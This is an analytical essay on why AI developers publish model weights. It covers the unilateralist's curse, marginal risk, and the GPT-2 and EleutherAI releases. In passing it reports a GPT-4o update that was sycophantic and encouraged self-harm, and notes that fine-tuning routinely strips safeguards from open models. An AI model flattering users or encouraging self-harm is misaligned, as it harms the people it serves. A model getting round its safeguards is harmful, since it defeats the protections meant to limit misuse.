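# Why some AI developers release model weights: low estimates of risk or different values

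## Open-weight release and the unilateralist's curse

In an open-weight release, a developer publishes an AI model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training, as files that anyone can download. Anyone with the files can run and modify the model. Meta, France's Mistral, and China's DeepSeek and Alibaba have all released capable models this way, as OpenAI did in 2025. A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or a licensed host, and outsiders can only send it requests. Developers that keep their best models closed often cite safety, while those that publish weights cite the value of openness to science or the danger of letting only a few organizations control a powerful technology.

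Any developer with a capable enough model can settle this disagreement for everyone by releasing the weights, however many others hold back. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) argues that when any one of several well-meaning agents can take a step that affects everyone, and each follows its own judgement, they will take it too often. The paper calls this tendency the unilateralist's curse. It implies that releasers (developers that publish the weights of a model near the most capable of its day) will tend to be the ones who most underestimate the harm.

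### Weights and what a download permits

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that does arithmetic with them. Finding the weights takes a great deal of computing. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) estimates that the computing time used to train Meta's Llama 2 models would cost about $6 million at February 2024 cloud prices. Downloading the finished files costs next to nothing.

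A developer that hosts its model can screen requests and answers with separate filters, ask customers to identify themselves, watch for abuse and close accounts. It loses these controls over copies that users download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can trivially switch off any filter released with the weights. They can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on examples they choose, to remove its refusals or add a capability it lacked. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Enough fine-tuning will remove any model's safeguards, so Casper and colleagues think developers can at most hope to make the process onerous.

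Some of this applies to closed models as well. Users trick hosted models into giving forbidden answers, and some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, which researchers have used to wear safeguards away. The largest open models also need a lot of hardware and expertise. For that reason Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect the misuse of frontier open models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. (Z.ai, a Chinese developer that publishes its own weights, wrote that framework jointly with the safety organisation Concordia AI, so it is partly a releaser's account of the risks.)

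The features that make open-weight release risky also produce its benefits. Researchers who want to examine a model's internal workings usually need the weights, and the release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent safety researchers study a model close to the frontier. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone. Speakers of a language with no commercial market can adapt a model themselves. A developer probably could not offer all of these benefits and keep the controls of a hosted service, since both the good and the bad uses depend on people being able to run the model without the developer's involvement.

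A developer cannot fully withdraw model weights once it has released them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind its chatbot, and outside evaluators found the new version sycophantic and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this case with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the open models that OpenAI released later that year, which was being downloaded over 3 million times a month when they wrote. If a similar fault had been found in that model, OpenAI could have asked hosting sites to remove the files, but it could not have recalled the copies people already had or stopped them from sharing those copies. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), nobody can ensure that every existing copy receives a safety update either.

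Tse and colleagues call open-weight releases "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back. Waiting therefore keeps both options open for a developer in doubt, but it forgoes whatever good the release would have done in the meantime.

People often call open-weight models "open source", which overstates what the public gets. Open-source software comes with the source code needed to rebuild the program. Rebuilding an AI model requires the training data and training code, and most developers that publish weights withhold at least the data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has published a definition for AI that requires a description of the data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found none that met this requirement.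 Fully open models are unusual, though a public consortium in Switzerland has published weights, data and training code together.

The weights matter most for safety because a user needs them to run and alter the model. A licence can forbid certain uses, such as military use, but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, judge such terms hard to enforce against someone who already has the files.

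### Marginal risk

Most participants in the debate now accept that the harm to count is marginal risk, meaning what a release adds to what people could already do with existing models and other tools. An open model that only repeats Wikipedia's information about a pathogen, for example, adds nothing to the danger from that pathogen. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* described a high-level consensus on this. Its definition allows marginal risk to be negative, since a release may also lower a risk, for instance by giving defenders a better tool.

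Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure. The analyst names a specific threat and who would carry it out, and establishes how large the threat already is without open models and what defences exist. The analyst then assesses what open models add, how easily defences could adapt, and which assumptions the answer depends on. When they checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps, they found the analysis incomplete in six. They also applied the steps to two cases. On the evidence of early 2024, they found that open models added little to the automated discovery of software flaws, because attackers had long had tools for it, though this may well not hold for later models. They found that open models added a great deal to the making of sexual images of real people without consent, because anyone could fine-tune an image model on a particular person and share the tuned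 model with people who had no technical skill.

The marginal risk of a release depends heavily on the baseline. A developer can compare its release with a world that has no such model, with the same model offered only through a hosted service, or with the open models that others have already published. OpenAI's researchers used the last comparison for gpt-oss in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). With that baseline, each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of developers could each correctly report a small marginal risk while the total grew large.

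Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure offers no way to weigh the risks of a release against its benefits or the downsides of *not* releasing, and that it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. They also acknowledge that it does not coordinate the various actors who affect the outcome. One developer estimates the marginal risk of one model, but the unilateralist's curse arises when several developers make such estimates separately and any one of them can act alone.

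### The curse as a calculation

Bostrom and colleagues model N agents, each of whom could undertake some initiative. The initiative's true value to the common good, V*, may be positive or negative and is the same whoever acts. Each agent sees only V* plus its own random error d, which is independent of the others' errors, and goes ahead if the sum is above zero. For a release of model weights, V* would be the benefit of the release minus its marginal harm.

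Suppose that V* is negative, so that everyone ought to hold back. An agent gets this wrong when its error is large enough to lift the estimate above zero, that is, when d is greater than −V*. If F(x) stands for the probability that an error is no larger than x, then a single agent correctly holds back with probability F(−V*). All N of them hold back with probability F(−V*)^N, because the errors are independent. The probability P that at least one agent goes ahead is whatever remains:

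P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

If V* = −1 and the errors follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation one, the loss from acting is as large as a typical error in estimating it. F(1) is 0.841, so a lone agent acts wrongly 15.9% of the time. With four agents, the probability that at least one acts is 1 − 0.841^4, or 49.9%. (The 2016 paper describes this as "passing 50% for just four agents", which rounds up slightly.) A fifth agent raises the probability to 57.8%. The same formula gives the other values below.

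| Number of agents | V* = −0.5 | V* = −1 | V* = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 77.1% | 49.9% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 57.8% | 10.9% |
| 10 | 97.5% | 82.2% | 20.6% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 96.8% | 36.9% |

When an initiative is only mildly bad, somebody nearly always undertakes it. When it is very bad, a small group is fairly safe, but a large one is much less so. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) prove that the probability of someone acting approaches certainty as the group grows, unless errors have an upper limit and the harm exceeds it. In that case, nobody makes a big enough mistake to go ahead, so the curse does not apply to harms so obvious that no one could miss them.

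The opposite error is rare. If V* were +1, making the initiative worth undertaking, the group would fail to act only if all five agents underestimated its value enough to reject it, which happens about once in ten thousand cases.

Every agent in this story wants what is best for all and acts only when it believes that acting will help. Each agent's estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. The group is still biased towards acting, because the outcome depends only on the highest estimate. A larger group makes the average estimate more reliable, which is the point of Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. But it also pushes the highest estimate further above the truth. A shared optimistic bias would make things worse, but that would be a separate problem, and it would affect a single agent too.

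Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse. Suppose that five companies bid for land worth 100, and that each estimates its value with an error whose standard deviation is 10. The highest of the five estimates will average nearly 112. If each company bids its estimate, the winner will usually pay too much, because the company that overestimates most wins. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that everyone else in the room thought the item was worth less than the winner paid. The arithmetic is the same in the 2016 model, although its agents want the common good rather than a bargain for themselves. One difference that matters in practice is that the winning bidder bears the loss from overpaying, whereas the harm from a mistaken release falls on everybody.

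The paper's example of a clear mistake is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century the country had virtually no wild rabbits, though many people could have brought some in. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two from England, reportedly remarking that "a few rabbits could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. As in the model, one person's favourable estimate was enough to cause the release, and nobody could reverse it. Austin's motive fits the model less well, because he also spoke of "a spot of hunting" and so wasn't judging purely on behalf of the common good.

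### From rabbits to weights

Only a model's developer can publish it, barring theft, but several developers can each make a given level of capability available for download. The unilateralist's curse applies fairly well to that decision. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can freely publish a kind of model that another considers too dangerous to open. They cite a 2024 estimate that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, and Mozilla reported an average lag of about four months in September 2026. The two figures rest on different measures, but both imply that several developers reach a given level within a year or two of one another, and each then has to decide whether to release. Bostrom and colleagues find that the curse is milder when others can undo the act and more severe when they cannot, as with released weights.

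The least realistic assumption is that developers' errors are independent. AI developers read each other's papers and run many of the same tests, so their errors presumably overlap. If the errors overlapped completely, P in the main example would stay at 15.9% regardless of the number of developers. The actual overlap is somewhere between none and complete, and nobody has measured it. The percentages in the table are therefore better read as showing the direction of the bias than as a forecast about any actual release.

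As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose the "principle of conformity". An agent "acting out of concern for the common good in a unilateralist situation" should become less likely to undertake the initiative alone, or to spoil it alone when it needs everyone's participation. The agent should lower that likelihood to a level at which, if everyone followed the same policy, the group would be expected beforehand to act neither too often nor too seldom. Agents might comply by deliberating together, by lowering their own estimates or by deferring to the group.

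This argument assumes that an initiative has a single true value, V*. Bostrom and colleagues leave open what the common good is, but the agents in their model agree about it and differ only in their estimates of what an initiative would contribute to it. Under these assumptions, a developer that publishes weights when its peers would not has probably misjudged the harm.

The releasers instead say that they value openness and dispersed power more than their critics do. These are recognised goods. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that some models might enable acute misuse if opened, and that others might hinder open science or concentrate a great deal of power if kept closed. Two developers could agree on the probability of every harm and still disagree about whether to release, because they weigh those outcomes differently. There would then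 be no common V* for either to misjudge. Do the releasers see less danger than the developers that hold back, or do they see the same danger and accept it for the sake of something else?

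## How optimism, principle and self-interest can be told apart

A developer that publishes weights while its peers hold back may do so out of optimism, principle or self-interest. An optimistic outlier shares its peers' values but estimates that release will do less harm. A principled dissenter cares more about openness or dispersed power, and would still release if it accepted its peers' estimate of the harm. A self-interested releaser publishes because doing so brings it customers, recruits or standing, or damages its rivals.

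### The decision as a sum

Suppose that a developer's net judgement of a release, S, is the sum of three parts:

S = C + O + I

A developer releases a model's weights when S, the sum of C, O and I, is above zero. C is the developer's estimate of the consequences for things that all developers care about, such as lives, security and useful research. O is the value it places on openness and dispersed power for their own sake, and I is its private interest. In the basic model of the unilateralist's curse, O is the same for every developer and I is zero, so developers differ only because of errors in C.

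The units below are arbitrary.

| Developer | C | O | I | S | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical developer | −2.0 | +1.0 | 0 | −1.0 | withholds |
| Optimistic outlier | −0.5 | +1.0 | 0 | +0.5 | releases |
| Principled dissenter | −2.0 | +2.5 | 0 | +0.5 | releases |
| Self-interested releaser | −2.0 | +1.0 | +1.5 | +0.5 | releases |

An outsider who sees only the decisions cannot tell the optimist from the dissenter. If new evidence lowered everyone's C by one point, all three releasers would fall to −0.5 and withhold. The optimist and the dissenter would decide differently only if one part changed by itself. With the typical developer's estimate, the optimist would withhold, but the dissenter already holds that estimate and releases anyway.

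Some developers would not fit any of these descriptions cleanly. One with C at −1.5, O at +1.5 and I at +0.5 also reaches +0.5. It would stop releasing weights if any of the three returned to the typical level, so no single one is its real motive.

It is also easy to misjudge whether an argument rests on optimism, principle or self-interest. Many arguments for openness are claims about consequences. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a race between attackers and defenders to find a substitute for a withheld model. If attackers find one sooner, withholding gives them an advantage. Commey notes that this doesn't make release the better choice, because opportunistic misuse or irreversible losses can outweigh it. In one version of the model, each of four policies, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted weights, is best for some inputs. Two developers with the same values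 could therefore choose opposite policies because they disagree about how fast attackers find substitutes. A developer that releases weights because of such an estimate is optimistic about release, even if it is pessimistic about AI in general.

The reasons for publishing dangerous information can be mixed. In 1979 *The Progressive*, an American magazine, published an explanation of how the hydrogen bomb works, which its staff had pieced together. According to Bostrom and colleagues, the staff accepted that this might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa to get the bomb, but argued that undermining nuclear secrecy was worth it. Conceding the harm suggests that they were dissenting on principle, though they also relied on a forecast that could have been wrong, since they believed that secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

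### What the theory says about values and self-interest

In the basic model, nobody acts from self-interest. In a note to the 2013 version of their paper, Bostrom and colleagues consider agents who do, and give two ways they can act against the common good. Their interests may conflict with it, or they may overestimate their own gain. The first can happen even with perfect information, so better estimates of risk would not help. The second resembles the ordinary winner's curse. If several companies consider release as a business strategy, the one that goes ahead will tend to be the one that most overestimates the return.

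A self-interested agent may not know that it is self-interested. Another note in the 2013 version says that the bosses of a criminal cartel might believe they are serving the common good. The 2016 version makes the milder point that governments often defend their vetoes in the United Nations Security Council by appeal to the common good, although some of these vetoes presumably reflect national interests. A developer's sincere account of its own motives is therefore weak evidence about whether it is self-interested.

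The 2013 version of the theory allows an initiative to have intrinsic value, apart from anyone's wellbeing, and allows that value to count as part of the common good. If openness has intrinsic value, that value is part of V*, the true value of the release. A developer that overrates openness would then be misjudging V*, as would one that underrates the danger, and the curse would apply to both errors.

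Whether that view is right depends on whether there is a fact about how much openness is worth. Hornbein (2020) argued in *The unilateralist's "curse" is mostly good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that unilateral action has mostly done good. A commenter replied that the argument for the curse assumes that everyone acts for the common good. If agents have fundamentally different values or subconscious incentives, it no longer follows that they will act more often than they ought. The commenter, a self-described anti-realist (someone who denies that there are moral facts independent of what people value), gave the example of Galileo's case, saying that the commenter and the Church hold different ethical views and so disagree about what the common good is.

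The reply is right that the conclusion no longer follows automatically. If most developers care less about openness than they should by some standard, the group may release too seldom by that standard. But the reply is wrong if it means that a developer with unusual values can ignore the curse. The dissenter in the table still relies on an estimate of consequences, and if that estimate is too optimistic, it can make a release that is a mistake even by its own values. Economists have studied the same mixture of values and estimates in auctions.

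### Common and private values at auction

In a private-value auction, each bidder knows what the item is worth to them, and other people's valuations don't affect that. *The quest for the perfect auction* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2020) gives the example of a charity auction for dinner with a celebrity. The person who wants the dinner most wins. The winner has no reason for regret on learning that everyone else would have paid less, so there is no winner's curse.

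In a common-value auction, the item is worth the same to every bidder, but nobody knows exactly how much. For example, diamond dealers might bid for a rough stone that they all mean to cut and sell. The winner's curse arises in these auctions, and a sensible bidder allows for it by bidding below their own estimate.

People do not reliably make this allowance. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) tabulates results from experiments that Holt and Sherman published in 1994, in which buyers made bids that a seller could accept or refuse. In the version with a winner's curse, the average bid was 3.78, against about 3.00 for a fully rational bidder. In the version with no curse, the average was 2.03, close to the rational 2.00. The buyers bid too much when they needed to consider what the seller's acceptance would imply about the item's value. A developer could easily miss the same step when it finds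 that its peers have all declined to release.

Most real auctions involve both private and common values. A house buyer, for example, cares about the floor plan and the resale price. Goeree and Offerman (1999), in *Competitive Bidding in Auctions with Private and Common Values*, model bidders who know their own costs but can only estimate the common value. The highest bidder may have low costs, a high estimate or both. A bidder with moderate costs and an overly optimistic estimate can beat a rival who would have made better use of the item.

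Release resembles this mixed auction. C is an estimate of something common to all developers, while O and I differ between developers for reasons that need not involve error. Developers plainly disagree about the consequences, so the purely private case does not apply. How much optimism a release reveals should therefore depend on how much developers' estimates vary compared with everything else that differs between them.

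### What a release reveals

Suppose that C, O and I vary independently among developers and that each follows a bell curve. S then follows a bell curve too. Let its mean be −1, as for the typical developer in the table, and its variance 1. About 15.9% of developers will have an S above zero and release. The average S among them is

−1 + φ(1) / (1 − Φ(1)) = −1 + 1.53 = 0.53

where φ(1) is the height of the standard bell curve one standard deviation above its centre, and 1 − Φ(1) is the area under the curve beyond that point. The average releaser thus stands 1.53 above the average developer.

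To divide the 1.53 among the three parts, take all the developers whose S lies some distance x above the mean. With independent, normally distributed parts, their C lies above its own mean by

x × Var(C) / Var(S)

on average, and the same holds for O and I with their own variances. A part that hardly varies can hardly account for an unusual total. Averaging over all releasers, each part's share of the excess equals its share of the variance.

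If risk estimates supply a quarter of the variance and values the rest, with private interest the same for everyone, the average releaser is 0.38 more optimistic than the average developer and values openness 1.14 more. Other divisions give other answers:

| Share of variance from risk estimates | Average optimism of releasers | Releasers more optimistic than the average developer |
|---|---|---|
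| 0% | 0 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.15 | 69% |
| 25% | 0.38 | 80% |
| 50% | 0.76 | 92% |
| 100% | 1.53 | 100% |

Even when values account for most of the variance, then, four in five releasers are more optimistic than average. The inference is weaker for a developer known to value openness. Suppose that estimates again account for one quarter of the variance, and that a releaser is known to value openness at 2.5, as much as the principled dissenter in the first table. It would have released with an average estimate or even a somewhat pessimistic one, so its release is only weak evidence about C. Its expected optimism is 0.14, and the chance that it is more optimistic than average is 59%. A releaser with average values and no special interest would have an expected optimism of 1.19. Evidence about a releaser's principles is therefore also indirect evidence about its optimism.

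This example is only an illustration, because nobody seems to have measured the variances, and the share due to estimates probably differs from one danger to another. Armstrong argues that people reach very different views about tail risks (small chances of enormous harm) because there is little data and they have to depend on models. If so, estimates would supply more of the variance for a danger such as an engineered pandemic than for one with a long record, and a release would indicate more optimism. Shared evidence would reduce the share due to estimates. If common testing halved the spread of estimates in the example, their share of the variance would drop from 25% to about 8%, and the decision to release would reflect little besides values.

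"Optimism" here also means only a higher estimate than the average developer's. If the average developer is too pessimistic, the optimist may be right.

The exact shares depend on the bell curves. Whatever the distributions, though, releasers are on average at least as optimistic as developers as a whole if the three parts are independent, because a higher C always makes release at least as likely. Comparisons between two individual developers are less reliable. Goeree and Offerman prove that the average estimate never falls as the total rises for a family of smooth, single-peaked distributions that includes the normal. They also construct an example in which costs and estimates each fall into two separate clusters, and a slightly higher total can go with a much lower estimate. If AI developers form a camp devoted to openness and a camp indifferent to it, the more eager of two releasers may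 be the one who thinks the risk is higher.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, because a developer's values can affect its estimate of risk. A developer that loves openness may take ambiguous evidence of harm less seriously. If O and C had a correlation of 0.5 in the example, the average optimism of releasers would rise from 0.38 to 0.54. Some of that optimism would come from their values, so it would no longer make much sense to separate the effect of principle from that of optimism. Armstrong describes something similar among researchers who made flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them, whose principles, interests and low estimates of the risk supported one another. When critics challenged them, they tended to rely on internal reviews, on reviewers with closely aligned priorities and on general arguments for the pursuit of knowledge, and they naturally defended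 their own field.

The correlation could also be negative. A developer may care about dispersing power because it expects AI to be very powerful, and for the same reason it may expect misuse to do more harm. In the example, a correlation of about −0.58 would eliminate the releasers' average optimism.

### Four tests

Since a single release says so little about why a developer made it, one has to look at the rest of its conduct. Four questions help:

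1. Does the developer state a lower risk than its peers do?
2. Does it withhold a model when its own estimate of the harm rises?
3. Does it go on releasing when release becomes costly to it?
4. Does the value it cites govern its other choices, such as whether it publishes data and code and what its licences allow?

Comparing the risks that developers state is the most direct test of optimism, but a developer that releases weights has an incentive to state a low figure whatever it believes, so a low figure is only modest evidence of a low estimate. A developer that describes the danger much as its peers do and releases anyway gives better evidence, because the admission doesn't help it, and it is probably not unusually optimistic. The figures must also be for the same risk, with the same baseline and the same assumptions about what withholding the weights would achieve. CFG's *Can open weight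 models ever be safe* observes that release decisions rest solely on each developer's judgement, with no shared standards, so comparable figures will often be missing.

If a developer withholds weights when its risk estimate rises, the estimate affects its decision. This does not show that the estimate was low to begin with, since the optimist and the dissenter in the first table stop releasing at the same moment. They differ in the harm they will accept, with the optimist stopping when C reaches −1.0 and the dissenter only when it reaches −2.5. A developer that never withholds, whatever it finds, has either an enormous attachment to openness or an enormous stake in release. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) objects to this attitude, which it calls "an ideological commitment that weights should always be public", and asks for a cost-benefit analysis each time.

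Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist whom Bostrom and colleagues discuss, changed his conduct as his estimates of risk changed. In 1939 he realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he judged a German bomb likely enough that he confided in colleagues. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Few AI developers are likely to leave such clear evidence of their motives. A company may stop publishing weights just as its models become valuable enough to sell, when concern for safety and the pursuit of profit would lead to the same decision. There would be stronger evidence of concern for safety if a company withheld one model that tested as dangerous but kept publishing others of similar commercial value.

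The question about cost tests for self-interest. Economic models suggest when release should be profitable. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) describes a trade-off between immediate revenue from licences and faster improvement through outside contributions. Small firms with few products that could use those improvements prefer to stay closed, and firms that already dominate the market for such products gain little from outsiders. This implies that firms in between gain the most from openness. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) adds that openness makes a model cheaper for customers to adapt now but can also make it easier for them to switch to a competitor later. A firm might therefore open its models for some years and then close them as its market position shifts, even if its values stay the same.

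In the first table, if release stops being profitable and I falls to zero, the self-interested releaser withholds the weights and the other two still release them. Continuing at a loss is therefore good evidence against self-interest, though it doesn't show whether the developer is an optimist or a dissenter. Stopping is harder to interpret, because a developer that sincerely valued openness might still give up release if it threatened the company's survival. The costs of release are also hard for outsiders to see. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) uses the term "strategic market openness" for cases where openness closely fits a firm's goals, whether commercial or not, and in such cases the firm may never have to choose between the two. Acting on principle can also serve a company's interests, since publishing its work may make it easier to hire researchers who believe in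 publishing.

Finally, a value that leads a developer to release weights should also affect its other choices about openness. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) separate AI into components that can each be open or closed, including compute, data, source code, model weights and system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model). Which components a developer opens should depend on its values. A developer that cites scientific norms should want to publish data and training code, because other scientists need them to reproduce its results. One that cites the need to disperse power should care more about a licence that lets competitors use the model freely, and about releasing its best models as well as its small ones.

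When a developer praises openness but withholds something, the strength of the evidence for self-interest depends on what it withholds. Publishing training data may expose a developer to copyright claims, so even one that sincerely believes in open science might not do it. Restrictive licence terms are easier to give up. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, found that small changes to the licence, with no technical work, could fix most of the ways Meta's Llama 3.2 fell short of the standard definition of open source. If a developer praises openness but keeps such terms, the most likely explanation is that they benefit it commercially.

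## The copies of GPT-2 and EleutherAI's releases, 2019 to 2022

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It published only the smallest of the four versions, which had 124 million parameters, or weights, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to generate fake news, impersonate others by email or flood social media with abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI called a staged release. OpenAI published versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters in May, August and November, and looked for signs of misuse in between. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need many examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was generating one.

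The delay could last only until another group published its own copy of the model. OpenAI had described the model in a paper and published some of the code, and the training text came from public web pages, so anyone with enough computing time could make a copy. By 20 August, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had yet published a model of the largest size.

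Some developers that withheld their models thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford thesis based on 42 interviews, quotes the Israeli company AI21, which considered the fake-news risk overemphasised but followed OpenAI's lead out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about it. Hugging Face, which made a conversational AI system at the time, also waited. One interviewee there said that publishing first would have been unfair to OpenAI because Hugging Face had borrowed so much from GPT-2. An OpenAI employee thought that NVIDIA had withheld its own larger model to avoid bad publicity. A decision to withhold weights is therefore no better evidence of how much harm a developer expects than a decision to release them.

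The EFF, an American digital-rights group, called OpenAI's own choice a "unilateral decision" that endangered the field's norm of open publication. OpenAI did depart from the norm alone, but its decision left every other group free to publish, so it wasn't unilateral in the sense meant by the unilateralist's curse.

### Leahy's copy

In June 2019 Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had copied the largest version of GPT-2 and would publish it unless somebody changed his mind. He had spent about 200 hours on the project and used about $43,000 worth of computing time that Google gave him. He told Shevlane that he had thought OpenAI was a big organisation hoarding information out of greed. He also said that OpenAI's secrecy had made GPT-2 more enticing to copy, since "it was much cooler to do something scary". He therefore had some personal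 interest in the release, though not a commercial one.

Leahy emailed OpenAI and by the next day was on a call with Clark and some of GPT-2's creators. Clark explained in more detail how people might misuse the model, referring to Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy raised his estimate of the harm but still leaned towards publishing. He then spoke with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to build superintelligent AI safely. Shlegeris told him that the direct effects of releasing GPT-2 probably wouldn't be very bad, but that the precedent mattered. He argued that the developers of later, much more dangerous systems would need to be able to delay a release without others rushing ahead of them. Leahy agreed at once. He did not want to be the famous first person to break such a norm, and in a post called "The Hacker Learns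 to Trust" he announced that he would keep the model private.

In the earlier sum, Leahy's estimate of the consequences fell mainly because Shlegeris pointed out one that Leahy had left out. An assessment of what spammers and propagandists could do with the model would have missed it. Leahy had also sought out objections and acted on them, so this is an early example of deliberation as a way of conforming.

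This is a weak example of restraint, because the copy was bad. In an *Addendum*, Leahy reported its scores on standard tests of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. It scored 43.79 on one test, against GPT-2's 18.67, and 109.47 on another, against 8.63. He doubted that it was even as dangerous as the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had already published. He withheld it anyway, partly because someone might use it as a shortcut to a better model and partly because publishing it would undermine his message. By then, he had little to lose by withholding it, and doing so may have earned him more credit than releasing a failed copy would have. He had also already shared his code and instructions for building the dataset in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, which would help anyone with enough computing time try again.

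### OpenGPT-2 and the end of the delay

On 22 August, two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a full-sized copy of GPT-2, two days after OpenAI reported that nobody had done so. They and their colleagues wrote in *OpenGPT-2* that they wanted others to be able to build on the model. They argued that OpenAI's delay could work only if GPT-2 was hard to copy, and that two master's students with no experience in language modelling had copied it with about $50,000 of cloud computing. They also expected the release to help defenders, because researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had found that models like Grover, their generator of fake news articles, were also good at recognising machine-written text.

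Gokaslan and colleagues estimated that the marginal risk was low. They did not claim that openness was worth a serious harm. Their point about copying is strong for an attacker with money and some skill, but weaker for everyone else. Several groups had already copied GPT-2, but none had put the weights online, so this release let spammers download a model they could not have trained themselves.

The students had written to GPT-2's creators several times with technical questions and received no answer. According to Shevlane, they did not discuss the release with OpenAI's policy team. They therefore never had a conversation like Leahy's, and it is unknown whether one would have changed their minds.

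The students had nothing to sell, but their sponsor, Google, did. It supplied the computing time, as it had for Leahy and for Grover. Gokaslan told Shevlane that Google wanted more papers on models trained with its own chips, which competed with NVIDIA's, and that its team had asked the students to release the model quietly. The students wrote in their post that Google's support did not imply endorsement. A sponsor's private interest can evidently affect a release even when the people who make the decision gain little.

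In September the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model, and Grover's creators published their biggest version, reasoning that one more would do little harm now that similar models were public. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that the spread of such models also contributed to OpenAI's final release. Each release reduced the risk added by the next. Shevlane estimates that a malicious actor would have had to wait about four to seven months to download a model similar to the largest GPT-2, and he considers the staged release a partial success.

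When OpenAI published the full model in November, its *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code for doing so and no actual cases. Misuse was clearly possible, because OpenAI's partners at the Middlebury Institute had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist positions. But the full model seemed only slightly more dangerous than the next largest version. In a Cornell survey, people rated the credibility of its text 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the smaller model's.

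These findings give only modest support to the students' low estimate. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly watched public forums and could not rule out misuse by governments or sophisticated criminals. OpenGPT-2 had also been available for less than eleven weeks. Shlegeris had worried about a different harm, a weaker norm of caution in later years, and a lack of spam is no evidence about that.

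### EleutherAI's argument

In 2020 OpenAI built GPT-3, which had over a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, and offered it only as a hosted service. That July, Leahy and other volunteers founded EleutherAI to make a public copy. The group's history, *EleutherAI* (2022), describes the early members as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Stella Biderman, one of the group's leading researchers, later told the US Senate that the founders thought OpenAI was stifling innovation and research by not releasing GPT-3.

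In 2021 EleutherAI defended its plan in *Why Release a Large Language Model*. The post calls AI safety perhaps the most important problem to work on and argues from three premises that release would be good for society.

The first premise is that some important safety research requires access to large trained models. EleutherAI thought that the first AI capable of transforming society might be little more than a scaled-up version of existing language models, so researchers could learn about its dangers by studying smaller models of the same kind. They would need a model's weights to examine its internal workings, and they would need large models because some abilities appear only in those. GPT-3 already existed and had not caused a catastrophe, so EleutherAI was confident that models of that size were not "world-endingly dangerous". There was therefore time to do the research safely before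 more dangerous models arrived.

Second, the post claims that over 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published its paper. The paper showed that anyone with enough money could build such a model by scaling up a known design, and several companies were already doing so. The post adds that the most dangerous 1% of actors probably cause more than 99% of the harm. Those actors have money, so withholding weights would not stop them.

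The post's third premise, about disinformation, is that delaying the release of language models would not fix a society that is easy to deceive, just as banning Photoshop would not have solved the problem of faked pictures. Troll farms were already cheap, and researchers would need to study machine-written text to develop defences against it.

Some evidence supports the premise about safety research. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) lists a number of papers on the limits and ethics of language models that earlier public releases had made possible. But this evidence supports access for researchers, not necessarily for everyone. Grover's creators had at first given their largest model to researchers who asked by email. That was a way to get most of the research benefit without a public download, although they often checked applicants only by searching the web for their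 names.

The 99% figures are guesses, but most of the argument depends on them, because without them the first two premises support opposite conclusions. Researchers need the release because they can't afford to train a large model themselves, and the same is true of many people who would misuse one. EleutherAI can help researchers without adding much harm only if poorly funded misusers do very little of the total damage. This is plausible for state propaganda, but much less so for harms that many people commit on a small scale, such as the fake sexual images that open image models made easy to produce.

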